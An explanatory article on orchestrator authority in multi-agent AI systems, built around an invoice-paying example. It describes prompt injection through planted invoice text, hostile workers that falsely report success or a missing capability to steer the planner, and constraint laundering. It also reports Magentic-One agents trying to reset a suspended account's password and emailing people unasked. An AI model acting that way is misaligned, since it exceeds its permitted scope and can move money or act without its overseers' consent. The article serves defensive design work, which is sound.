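# How much authority orchestrator agents should hold in hierarchical AI systems

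## What orchestrator agents are and what authority they can hold

An orchestrator agent is an AI program that divides a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines the results. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that can use tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a bank's payment service, over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents that receive the parts are called workers, and an orchestrator and its workers form a hierarchical agent system. Developers have built such systems to write software, do scientific research and operate computers.

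Anyone who builds a hierarchical AI system has to decide how much the orchestrator may do itself. A worker needs access to whatever its part of the task involves, but the orchestrator's needs are less obvious. An orchestrator that only plans and assigns work may need no tools, while one that must take over when a worker fails may need every tool the workers have.

### How a hierarchical system runs

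A company might pay its suppliers through four agents. An orchestrator receives requests from the finance staff. An invoice reader opens suppliers' emails and attachments. A ledger agent reads and updates the company's accounts, including purchase orders and suppliers' bank details. A payment agent sends transfers through the bank.

A run starts when, for example, someone in finance asks the orchestrator to pay this week's invoices. The orchestrator writes a plan, which might be to read the new invoices, match each one to a purchase order, pay those that match and list the rest for a person. It then delegates, sending the invoice reader a written instruction. The reader makes tool calls, which are structured requests for ordinary software to perform one operation, such as opening a file. It reports each invoice's supplier name, amount and account number to the orchestrator. The orchestrator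 passes these to the ledger agent for matching, then tells the payment agent what to send and where. As reports come in, the orchestrator compares them with the plan. If the ledger agent finds no order for two of the invoices, the orchestrator can replan, perhaps by asking the reader to look for a missing page or leaving both invoices for a person.

Commercial products work similarly. Microsoft (2026) offers a pattern called Magentic, in which a manager agent plans the work, assigns it to specialist agents, reviews their progress after each round and changes course if they stall. The developer still picks the participants and sets the guardrails. A user can also approve the manager's plan, or send it back with comments, before any of it runs. A sample configuration caps a run at ten rounds, three rounds without progress and two resets of the plan.

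In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the main agent reads a short description of each available worker and delegates when a task matches one. Each worker has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at one time) and returns only a summary, so the main agent may never see the material it acts on. For the invoice company, this means a supplier's document need not enter the orchestrator's context, but the orchestrator can't tell from the reader's summary alone whether the summary is wrong. Hierarchies can also have more than two levels. *Subagent Delegation*, Nous Research's documentation for an agent named Hermes, describes how a worker can also be an orchestrator that waits for its own workers' results and combines them.

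A planner decides the steps, and an executor carries them out with tools. One agent can fill both roles. The payment agent is an executor. The orchestrator is a planner, but it also becomes an executor if it sends a transfer itself.

### Permission, authority and influence

An orchestrator may hold permissions to use tools and data, and it may hold the power to grant permissions to workers. Its job also gives it the power to choose workers and instruct them. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, similarly divides authority into tool permissions, credentials and budgets; the right to delegate; and control over routing. A designer can give an orchestrator tool permissions without the power to grant them, or that power without the tools, so its tool list alone doesn't show how much authority it has.

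A permission is an operation that the system lets an agent perform directly. For example, the payment agent has permission to send transfers, but the invoice reader does not.

The power to grant permissions matters because an orchestrator can use it to regain authority its designer has taken away. For example, denying an orchestrator permission to make payments limits it very little if it can create a worker with that permission. Saltzer and Schroeder described this problem for file access in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, one must check whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara may change the list of who has access, whether O'Hara may change who may change that list, and so on.

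In some products, workers inherit their tool access from the orchestrator. Claude Code workers get all but a few of the main conversation's tools unless the developer restricts them further, and one built-in worker, Explore, can read files but not write them. Hermes workers also inherit tool access. In such products, removing a tool from the orchestrator can also remove it from the workers, unless the developer equips them separately. A company that wants an orchestrator with fewer permissions than its workers has to set each worker's access another way, for example by having an administrator set it in advance.

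That leaves the power to choose and instruct, which no design can remove without abolishing the orchestrator. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give it a separate place in their formal model. When agent *a* uses tool *t*, they write the action as (*a*, *t*, *args*), where *args* holds the details of the call. When one agent writes to another, the action is (*a*₁, *a*₂, *msg*). Suppose the orchestrator performs

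(orchestrator, payment agent, "send 9,400 euros to account X")

and the payment agent then performs

(payment agent, transfer, 9,400 euros to account X).

The money moved because of what the orchestrator wrote, but the orchestrator made no tool calls itself. It would therefore not have violated a rule that governs only tool calls.

Computer scientists call the kind of power the orchestrator has here authority. Miller and Shapiro distinguished it from permission in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, while authority covers all the effects it can cause, whether directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file and Bob may not, but Alice may write to Bob and sends him copies. Bob therefore has authority to read the file without having permission. His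 authority depends partly on Alice's permissions to read the file and write to him, and partly on how she behaves. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of both terms in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

An agent's authority depends on how the programs it calls behave, as well as on its own permissions. In *Permity*, on a mailing list about access control, Nicol (2026) proposed one new word for both permission and authority. Alan Karp, another member of the list, replied with a case that needs two words. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a company's home page. When a visitor requests the page, the server reads the file and the visitor sees the contents, so the visitor has authority without permission. Karp added that a person's authority changes if the program they call changes its behaviour, even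 though their permission stays the same. In the same way, the orchestrator's authority shrinks if the payment agent starts refusing every transfer that lacks a matching purchase order.

Authority is what an agent can bring about, alone or with others, by any route the rules allow. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to examine which combinations of participants can produce a given outcome, such as a bank payment that one employee requests and another approves. Influence is what an agent can cause by instructing or misinforming others, whether or not it has permission to do the same thing itself. An orchestrator with no permissions may still have considerable authority, which it exercises entirely through influence.

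### Four ideas from computer security

The argument over orchestrators borrows most of its vocabulary from older problems.

Least privilege is the principle that each part of a system should get only the permissions its job needs. It is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial. They argued for it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also warned that none of the eight was an absolute rule. Under this principle, the invoice reader should not have permission to send money, because it doesn't need that to read a PDF. The orchestrator's permissions depend on how its job is defined. It needs almost no tools if its job is only to assign work, but more if its job is to get the invoices paid.

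Miller and Shapiro pointed out a second ambiguity. It is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and they thought the difference enormous. They also showed that the minimum depends on how a program receives a request. The Unix command *cp foo.txt bar.txt* passes two file names to the copying program, so the program must be able to open any file the user might have named. The command *cat < foo.txt > bar.txt* makes the same copy but passes two files that are already open, so the program needs access to nothing else. Ji and colleagues apply least privilege to agents by treating any tool call or message beyond the minimum required for the user's request as privilege escalation, though they concede that this minimum is often unknown in advance.

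Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no party can complete it alone. The practice comes from bookkeeping, where it is meant to prevent fraud and error, and the textbook case is a cheque that needs two signatures. A clerk who can both add suppliers to the books and approve payments can pay a company that does not exist. David Clark and David Wilson brought the practice into the theory of computer security in a 1987 paper on commercial and military security policies. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a related idea, which they credited to Roger Needham, that a lock with two keys is sturdier than a lock with one. Different people can hold the keys, so a single deception or breach of trust is not enough to open it. They mentioned bank deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. The second is the best-known use of the two-person rule, which requires two authorised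 parties to take part in the same act.

A program is a confused deputy when someone gets it to use, on their behalf, permissions that they lack. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare had given its compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, permission to write in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

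Every line of the compiler's code was correct. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and being unable to state which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a token for the billing file, and could not have done so. Ji and colleagues find the same pattern among agents when one agent's message leads another to use permissions that the sender lacks. In the invoice company, the payment agent could be the orchestrator's confused deputy, and an orchestrator with payment permission could be the confused deputy of whoever wrote an invoice.

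An invoice could do that through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, which the model did. According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described attacks that arrive in material other than the user's input.

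Willison compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as a single block of text. Willison at first hoped for a similar separation in language models, but in April 2023 he added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time.

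### Two designs and three views

The invoice company could give its orchestrator either of two sets of permissions. In the broad design, the orchestrator can assign work and do everything its workers can: open suppliers' documents, edit the ledger and send transfers. In the narrow design, it can only assign work, which means sending instructions to the three workers and reading their reports.

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden line announcing new bank details and asking for immediate payment of everything outstanding. In the broad design, an orchestrator that follows this line can change the details and send the money without involving any other agent. In the narrow design, it has to ask the ledger agent to change the details and the payment agent to send the money. This separation can stop the theft only if those agents check the requests rather than doing whatever the orchestrator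 asks.

Suppose instead that the invoice reader has misread a decimal point and there is no thief. The broad orchestrator can check the invoice itself, while the narrow one can only ask the reader to look again and rely on the answer.

There are three competing views on how much authority an orchestrator should hold. The first is that it should have broad permissions of its own, because it sees the whole task and can repair what goes wrong. The second is that it should have few permissions, because every worker follows its instructions, and an error or planted instruction in the orchestrator should not be able to trigger a payment directly. The third is that no agent, including the workers, should have standing authority. A gateway outside the agents would hold it instead, and would check identity and rules before letting any request through.

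Four questions divide them:

1. Do planners and executors fail in different ways, and whose failures do more harm?
2. Does removing an orchestrator's permissions reduce what it can cause, given that it still instructs the agents that have them?
3. Can agents check one another as two people do, even when both run on the same model?
4. How much work goes unfinished when permissions are narrow?

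## The case for a powerful orchestrator

The case for a powerful orchestrator starts with the fact that it sees more than the other agents. In the invoice company, the agent that reads invoices sees what was billed but not what the company ordered. The ledger agent sees the order, and the payment agent sees only an amount and an account. The orchestrator has the request, the plan and every report, so it is best placed to notice that a supplier has billed twice for one delivery. On this view, it should also be able to fix the problem, by reopening the invoice, correcting the ledger or holding the payment, and should be accountable for the result. If other agents hold all the permissions, every correction requires another message, which can leave out something the next agent needs.

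Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives examples of stalls and lost context. At first, the lead agent gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The lead agent also waits for a whole batch of workers to finish and can't steer them while they run, so one slow search can hold up the whole system. Anthropic says multi-agent systems are a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and that most coding tasks have less work that can be done in parallel than research does.

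An orchestrator that could do the work itself would avoid some of these problems, but Anthropic addressed the duplicated searches by improving delegation. The lead agent now gives each worker an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

### What lead agents may do in existing designs

Anthropic's lead agent has a great deal of control over the research. It writes a plan and saves it to memory, decides how many workers to create, and can create more after reading their findings. The workers do the searching, and a separate agent adds the citations.

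In Anthropic's internal tests, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the list and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many. Much of the gain may come from this extra token use, which alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. These results support having an orchestrator, but they don't establish how many permissions it needs, because Anthropic did not compare lead agents with different permissions.

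Magentic-One, an earlier research system from Microsoft, separates control from permissions more sharply. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe an orchestrator with four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The orchestrator keeps two working documents, called ledgers. The task ledger holds the known facts, the facts still to find, some educated guesses and the plan. The orchestrator updates the progress ledger at every step by answering five questions:

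- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent get?

If the team stalls more than twice, the orchestrator works out what went wrong, rewrites the plan and restarts every agent with a cleared context. It also decides when the task is finished and writes the final answer. But it cannot click a link itself, so Fourney and colleagues compare it to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but has to talk someone else through it.

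"Magentic-One: A Generalist Multi-Agent System for Solving Complex Tasks" tested how much the orchestrator's control matters by substituting a simpler orchestrator that only chose which agent went next, with no ledgers, plan, loop checks or explicit instructions. Performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require several steps and tools, fell by 31%. Removing any one worker lowered performance by between 21% and 39%. The remaining agents sometimes found a way around a missing worker. When none of them could run code, for example, the file reader read the program and predicted its output.

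The orchestrator could see the whole task but did not judge it reliably. The second most common fault in the logs was accepting work as complete without enough checking. The agents also took steps nobody had asked for. When a test website suspended their account after repeated failed logins, they tried to reset its password. In a few other cases they tried to recruit people to help, for instance by emailing textbook authors. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a person stopped them. Fourney and colleagues concluded that agents should operate under "a strict principle of least privilege", although their own system is a leading example of central control.

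Current commercial advice follows a similar division. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (2026) describes a typical company assistant, based on several customers' systems. Its orchestrator checks whether a request is in scope and delegates it to specialist agents, which query the company's data and run code. The orchestrator in *Magentic-UI* (2025) can do a little more, since it can search the web and retrieve saved plans while drawing up a plan with the user. Claude Code is closer to the broad design, because its workers inherit most of the main agent's tools.

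Most of these orchestrators therefore have a lot of authority but few tool permissions. Their designers trust them to plan, instruct and judge, and in Anthropic's case to create workers. The evidence for central control of the plan is fairly good, but the evidence that the controlling agent should also be able to send money directly is much weaker.

### A planner that never reads outside text

An orchestrator that reads every report may also read text an attacker has planted in one. One response is to let it keep its power but prevent it from reading untrusted text. Willison proposed an early version, the dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a system named CaMeL.

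CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for carrying it out before the system opens any outside data. The interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter sends the document to a quarantined model, which can't call tools and returns the fact as a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) likens such a model to a pure function, which turns an input into an output and does nothing else. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks those origins against a policy before a tool call.

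For the request to pay this week's invoices, the privileged model might write:

```
for invoice in new_invoices():
    bill = extract(invoice, "order number, amount")
    order = find_order(bill.order_number)
    if order and order.amount == bill.amount:
        pay(order.account, order.amount)
    else:
        list_for_person(invoice)
```

Suppose one invoice contains the hidden line about new bank details. The privileged model finished writing the program before the system opened the invoice, so the line can't add a step that changes the ledger or pays everything outstanding. The quarantined model reads the line and may obey it, but it can only return a false order number or amount, and the money still goes to the account in the ledger.

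A less careful program might take the account number from the invoice. The record of origins is there to catch this. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets out the rule that a later system uses when it combines two values. If the values have sources *O*₁ and *O*₂ and trust levels *τ*₁ and *τ*₂, the result has

sources = *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ and trust = min(*τ*₁, *τ*₂).

When a program combines two values, the result keeps a record of every source and is only as trustworthy as the less trusted value. An account number from an invoice therefore stays untrusted however the program processes it, so a policy that accepts only trusted account numbers will block the payment.

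Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that separating the models protects control flow (which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions) but not data flow (the values used in those actions and conditions). In the program above, an invoice that quotes the number and amount of a different open order would cause the company to pay that order early, though to the right supplier. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives another example, in which the quarantined model drafts an email. The draft can carry the attacker's text to the recipient even though the planner never reads it.

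CaMeL's security has held up better than its usefulness. *Trident* (2026), which presents a rival system, retested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. None of the attacks on CaMeL succeeded. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 42% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83% for an agent with no defence. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 46% and 87%. The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence that CaMeL protects against attacks, because 34% of attacks succeeded against the undefended GPT-4.1 agent and none succeeded against the undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent.

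Attacks that plant false facts rather than instructions are harder to stop. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), CaMeL with its normal policies reduced their success rate only from 49.1% to 23.1%, partly because its code failed to track the origin of values extracted by the quarantined model.

### When the plan has to change

The main objection to shielding the planner is that much useful work can't be planned in advance. *Trident* gives the example of a manager who forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and several requests, and tells the agent to do whatever the email asks and pay from the team's account. A program written before the agent opens the email can't contain the right steps, because they are in the email. But if the planner reads the email, a false notice of new bank details reaches it along with the genuine requests.

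In 43 of the 45 tasks in ReplanInject, the paper's second benchmark, outside content determines part of the plan. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed only 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on outside data, a category that includes even the amount on an honest invoice. In another 377 runs, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed. An undefended agent completed about 86% of the tasks without an attack, but 68% of attacks on it succeeded.

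One answer is to write a plan with enough branches to cover whatever might happen. Foerster and colleagues tried this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that branches on questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?", a quarantined model helps answer them, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan never ran. CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo averaged 5 calls and 4 branches.

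The method worked better than its rigidity might suggest, but it reduced performance considerably. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the computer, the system solved 28% of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. An attacker who controls part of the screen can also still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, sending the program down a branch that suits the attacker. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two defences, one that compared the screenshot with the web page's code and one that asked a second model, and found attacks that got past both. A person can, however, inspect a finished plan before it runs.

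The *Trident* system instead lets the planner revise its plan but limits the information it can receive. The planner may send a quarantined model only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer about whether the email contains an invoice conveys at most one bit, and an answer about which of three known vendors sent it conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The planner can't read the invoice's amount or any free text, but it can pass them to a tool without reading them. Ordinary software adds up the bits from these answers and keeps the total within a budget *β*. A second budget, *σ*, covers other signals that an attacker might affect, such as whether a tool call failed. A third language model writes the task's security rules without seeing any outside content.

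The two budgets put a ceiling on the attacker's influence. Each bit at most doubles the number of different things the planner could have learned. If the user's inputs and the models' random choices stay the same, an attacker can therefore select among at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

different courses of events, counting the planner's proposals, the replies it gets and the calls that run. If both budgets are zero, the attacker can't change the course of events at all. *Trident* includes a proof of this, which the authors checked by computer.

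The ceiling is very high in practice. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits of the first budget and 5 to 10 of the second, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million courses of events. The budgets were set too high to stop anything in the main tests, and the paper credits its results to the sealed text, the rules and the user's review of doubtful calls.

Across four models, the system completed between 54% and 74% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while CaMeL completed 10% or less with the two models tested. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. The user had to consider about one request per run, and a run cost between $0.10 and $0.24, compared with less than $0.05 for an undefended agent. The hardest tasks were those in which outside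 content determined which actions to take, as the caterer's email does. The system completed only 22% to 41% of these under attack. Of the 48 failures examined, most came from mistakes by the models, and only one occurred because the planner needed text it could not read.

### Repairing a plan without reading the workers' reports

*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a full hierarchy of agents. It assumes that the orchestrator is trustworthy but that a worker may be hostile and use its reports to take over the plan. Each step of a plan names a worker, the capabilities it may use, its instruction and the earlier results it needs. Before a plan runs, software checks that the worker offers those capabilities, that the user has allowed them for this task, and that results go only to workers approved to receive them. A gateway then blocks any tool call outside the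 current step's capabilities.

A worker that can't finish a step does not explain why in its own words to the planner. It chooses from a fixed list of conditions, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted", and the planner sees only its choice. The planner can then repair the unfinished part of the plan with seven operations:

- run a step again
- reword its instruction
- change its capabilities
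- give it to another worker
- add a step
- remove a step
- change which earlier results a step receives

Software checks the repaired plan against the same rules, and the user must approve any capability beyond those they already allowed. The number of repairs is also limited.

In the invoice company, the ledger agent might be unable to match an invoice because the reader's report has no order number. It would report "input lacks required datum", and the planner could add a step for the reader to look for the number. A hostile reader could report a false condition and perhaps cause an unnecessary step, but it couldn't tell the planner that a supplier's bank details have changed.

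To test the system, Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks, each with an obstacle that appears only during the run. In one, the usual tool for reading invoices is broken. In another, a revenue figure exists only on a web page that the request doesn't mention. They ran each task five times with honest workers, for a total of 70 benign trials per system and model. They then made the file-reading worker hostile and gave it 14 different goals, such as ending the task early or getting another worker to run a harmful script. This produced 820 attack trials per system and model.

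They compared Kaer with Magentic-One, which has no defence against such attacks, and with ControlValve, an earlier defence that sets before the run which agents may act after which others and what instructions they may receive. They also tested a version of Kaer in which workers explain their failures in free text. Each cell below gives the share of benign trials completed, followed by the number of successful attacks out of 820.

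| System | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 91%, 533 | 79%, 428 | 84%, 409 |
| ControlValve | 54%, 248 | 34%, 161 | 54%, 175 |
| Kaer with free text | 74%, 199 | 60%, 194 | 51%, 227 |
| Kaer | 64%, 63 | 66%, 98 | 41%, 165 |

The versions in the last two rows differ only in whether they hide the workers' explanations. On GPT-5.6 Sol, hiding them cut successful attacks from 199 to 63. The effect on finished work is less certain. Kaer completed 45 benign trials on that model and the free-text version completed 52, but on GPT-5.6 Terra Kaer completed 46 and the free-text version 42. With only 14 tasks, differences of this size could easily depend on the choice of tasks.

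The gap between Kaer and Magentic-One is much larger, and it supports the original argument for an orchestrator that sees everything. Most of the tasks Kaer failed depended on something a worker discovered during the run, such as where the data was, and no condition on the fixed list can convey a location. Magentic-One's orchestrator reads the worker's reply and sends the next worker to the right place.

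Three kinds of attack still worked against Kaer. In one, the hostile worker reports success and includes instructions in its result, which the orchestrator passes to the next worker without the planner reading them. In another, the worker falsely reports that it lacks a capability, and the planner gives the step to the worker the attacker wanted. In the third, which was the most effective on the two GPT models, the worker does nothing and reports that it is done. On GPT-5.6 Sol, this succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads each reply and notices that the work is missing.

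Mallick and colleagues recovered some of this oversight by having a language model check every result a worker reports as a success. The checker can accept the result or replace it with a condition from the fixed list. Even if a hostile worker fools the checker, the planner receives nothing the worker couldn't have sent directly. In trials where the hostile worker always claimed success, the check raised the share of attacks that failed from about 87% to 96.8% on both GPT models. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, it also raised the number of benign trials completed from 29 to 38 out of 70. Most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited the planner's power to choose workers. The checker correctly rejected the hostile worker's result, but the planner then reassigned the step to the worker the attacker wanted.

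## The case for an orchestrator with few permissions

Any worker that reports to an orchestrator can mislead it. A malicious line planted in an invoice does little harm while only the invoice reader has seen it, but the orchestrator can turn it into instructions for the ledger and payment agents. The orchestrator can also spread honest mistakes. If it confuses two suppliers with similar names, every worker it briefs afterwards will begin with the wrong supplier.

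People who hold the second view conclude that the orchestrator should only assign work, so that another agent, or the software behind its tools, has a chance to refuse a bad request. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) place the orchestrator third in a hierarchy of five parties, below the human user and the organisation that runs the system and above the workers and the tools. They call it "not an inherently trusted decision-maker" and say the system should check each action it proposes against what the user delegated and against the origin of the material that prompted the action.

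### Privilege separation in OpenSSH

Ordinary software has used a similar arrangement, called privilege separation, for more than twenty years. A program that needs special permissions for a few operations splits into two parts. The larger part gives up those permissions and does most of the work, while the smaller part keeps them and performs those operations on request. A well-known example is OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, a 2003 paper by Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman, describes its design.

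An OpenSSH server must decode whatever arrives over the network before anyone has logged in, and a bug in that code could let an attacker take over the process. The server also needs administrator rights for tasks such as checking passwords, signing with its private key and opening a terminal for the user. When one process did both jobs, an attacker who took it over could control the whole machine. With privilege separation, the process that handles network data before login has almost no rights. A second process, called the monitor, holds the rights and accepts only a short list of requests, some of them only at certain stages of the login. An attacker who takes over the network process can send the monitor those requests but can't make it run an arbitrary command or hand over the key.

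In a hierarchy of agents, the orchestrator is like the network process, because it does much of the reasoning and receives material that originated outside the company. The payment agent, which holds one sensitive permission, is like the monitor.

However, OpenSSH is a good precedent for an orchestrator with few permissions only if the payment agent, or the tool it calls, looks up the purchase order and the supplier's account for itself. When OpenSSH's network process passes on a password, the monitor checks the password itself. A payment agent that reads "supplier confirmed, send 9,400 euros to account X" and sends the money has the monitor's permissions without its checks. The agent is also a language model that accepts free text, while the monitor is a small program with a fixed list of requests.

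### What official guidance recommends

Government agencies now recommend dividing agents' duties along these lines. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises developers to define separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries. The payment agent would be an actuator. The agencies also want developers to prevent agents from changing their own privileges, to make delegations expire, and to record who granted what.

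They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent, much like an orchestrator with broad permissions. For convenience, a company gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alert because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

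The agencies stop short of recommending that orchestrators have no tools. They also say that dividing work among planning, retrieval and execution agents may make it hard for investigators to find out which agent caused a wrong payment when each contributed to it. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of what the payment agent does.

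In July 2026, Microsoft gave similar advice about agents in general. An agent that both gathers evidence and fixes problems should use one role for reading and another for writing. It should have few permissions most of the time, gain more for a single workflow and lose them when the workflow ends. Microsoft also warns that permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. For example, an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can combine them in ways nobody approved. An orchestrator that holds all its workers' permissions is an extreme case. Microsoft also says tools "must re-check claims, roles, and scope on each call" rather than rely on the orchestrator to have done so, which is the kind of check that makes OpenSSH's monitor effective.

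OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security flaws, released its 2026 list for agentic applications in December 2025. Aikido, a security company, reports that the list introduces a principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. One entry covers the abuse of identity and privilege. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes patterns under this entry, including a manager with many privileges that gives a narrow worker its full access. An orchestrator with fewer permissions has less to hand over. But the entry also includes an agent with few privileges that relays valid-looking instructions to one with many. A narrow orchestrator could misuse the payment agent this way, so limiting the orchestrator's permissions reduces the first risk but not the second.

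### Lead agents that can only coordinate

Some coding assistants let the user restrict the lead agent's tools. CodeBuddy's *Agent Teams* describes a setting called Delegate Mode, which leaves the lead with five tools, for starting workers, stopping tasks, sending messages, asking the user questions and returning structured output. The lead can't read files, edit code or run commands.

CodeBuddy's Delegate Mode restricts only the lead agent. Workers have full access to tools by default, and the lead can set a worker's permission mode when starting it, including to "bypassPermissions". The lead can therefore give workers permissions that it lacks itself. CodeBuddy offers the mode mainly because a lead with tools sometimes starts doing the work itself instead of waiting for its workers. The mode would give little protection against a hijacked lead, which could start a worker with full access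 and tell it what to do.

A guide on claudefa.st described a similar mode for Claude Code in April 2026. By October, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* no longer included one. Leads in Claude Code also tend to do the work themselves, and Anthropic suggests telling them to wait. Workers start in the lead's permission mode, with one exception, so if the user lets the lead skip permission checks, the whole team skips them. The user can give a worker a different mode only after it starts.

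### Permissions that shrink down the chain

Least privilege needs a rule for what happens when one agent calls another. The usual rule is attenuation, under which authority may shrink but never grow as it passes from agent to agent. Surapani and colleagues regard this as a mark of a well-formed system. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, expresses it as a formula. If *A*ᵢ is the set of operations that party *i* may perform, then the authority of an agent at depth *k* in a chain of calls is

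*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₖ.

The agent can do only what every party in the chain may do. Adding another agent adds another set to the intersection, so the result can stay the same or get smaller but can't grow. (Besanson calls these sets authority, though they are closer to what Miller and Shapiro called permission.)

The rule protects against confused deputies. Suppose the invoice reader could write directly to the payment agent. The reader may open invoices and the payment agent may send transfers, but they have no permitted operation in common, so the reader can't get money moved whatever it writes. The bank's payment service has to apply the permissions of the whole chain, because if it checks only the payment agent's credentials, the transfer will go through.

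The same rule causes trouble for a narrow orchestrator. Suppose a finance employee asks the orchestrator to pay an invoice, and the orchestrator calls the payment agent:

| Party | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| Finance employee | read invoices, edit ledger, send transfers | read invoices, edit ledger, send transfers |
| Orchestrator | read invoices, edit ledger, send transfers | none of these |
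| Payment agent | send transfers | send transfers |
| Permitted to all three | send transfers | nothing |

In the narrow design, the payment agent loses its only permission as soon as the orchestrator calls it. SARC's procedure then aborts the workflow. To pay the invoice, the company would have to let the orchestrator send transfers too.

The problem extends to every worker the orchestrator calls. If worker *w* needs the set of permissions *N*w, the orchestrator must hold all of *N*w. It therefore needs at least the union of the permissions its workers need, which is the broad design. A rule intended to enforce least privilege thus gives the most permissions to the agent that, on this view, should have the fewest.

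Besanson's account of how rules fail in multi-agent systems helps explain why. One failure is "constraint laundering", in which an agent that isn't allowed to do something passes the job to an agent that is. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code forbid a worker that has been refused an action from getting around the refusal by passing the action to another worker. An orchestrator with few permissions looks the same when it asks the payment agent to send money. The formula contains only sets of permissions, so it can't distinguish a division of labour that the company intended from an attempt to evade a restriction.

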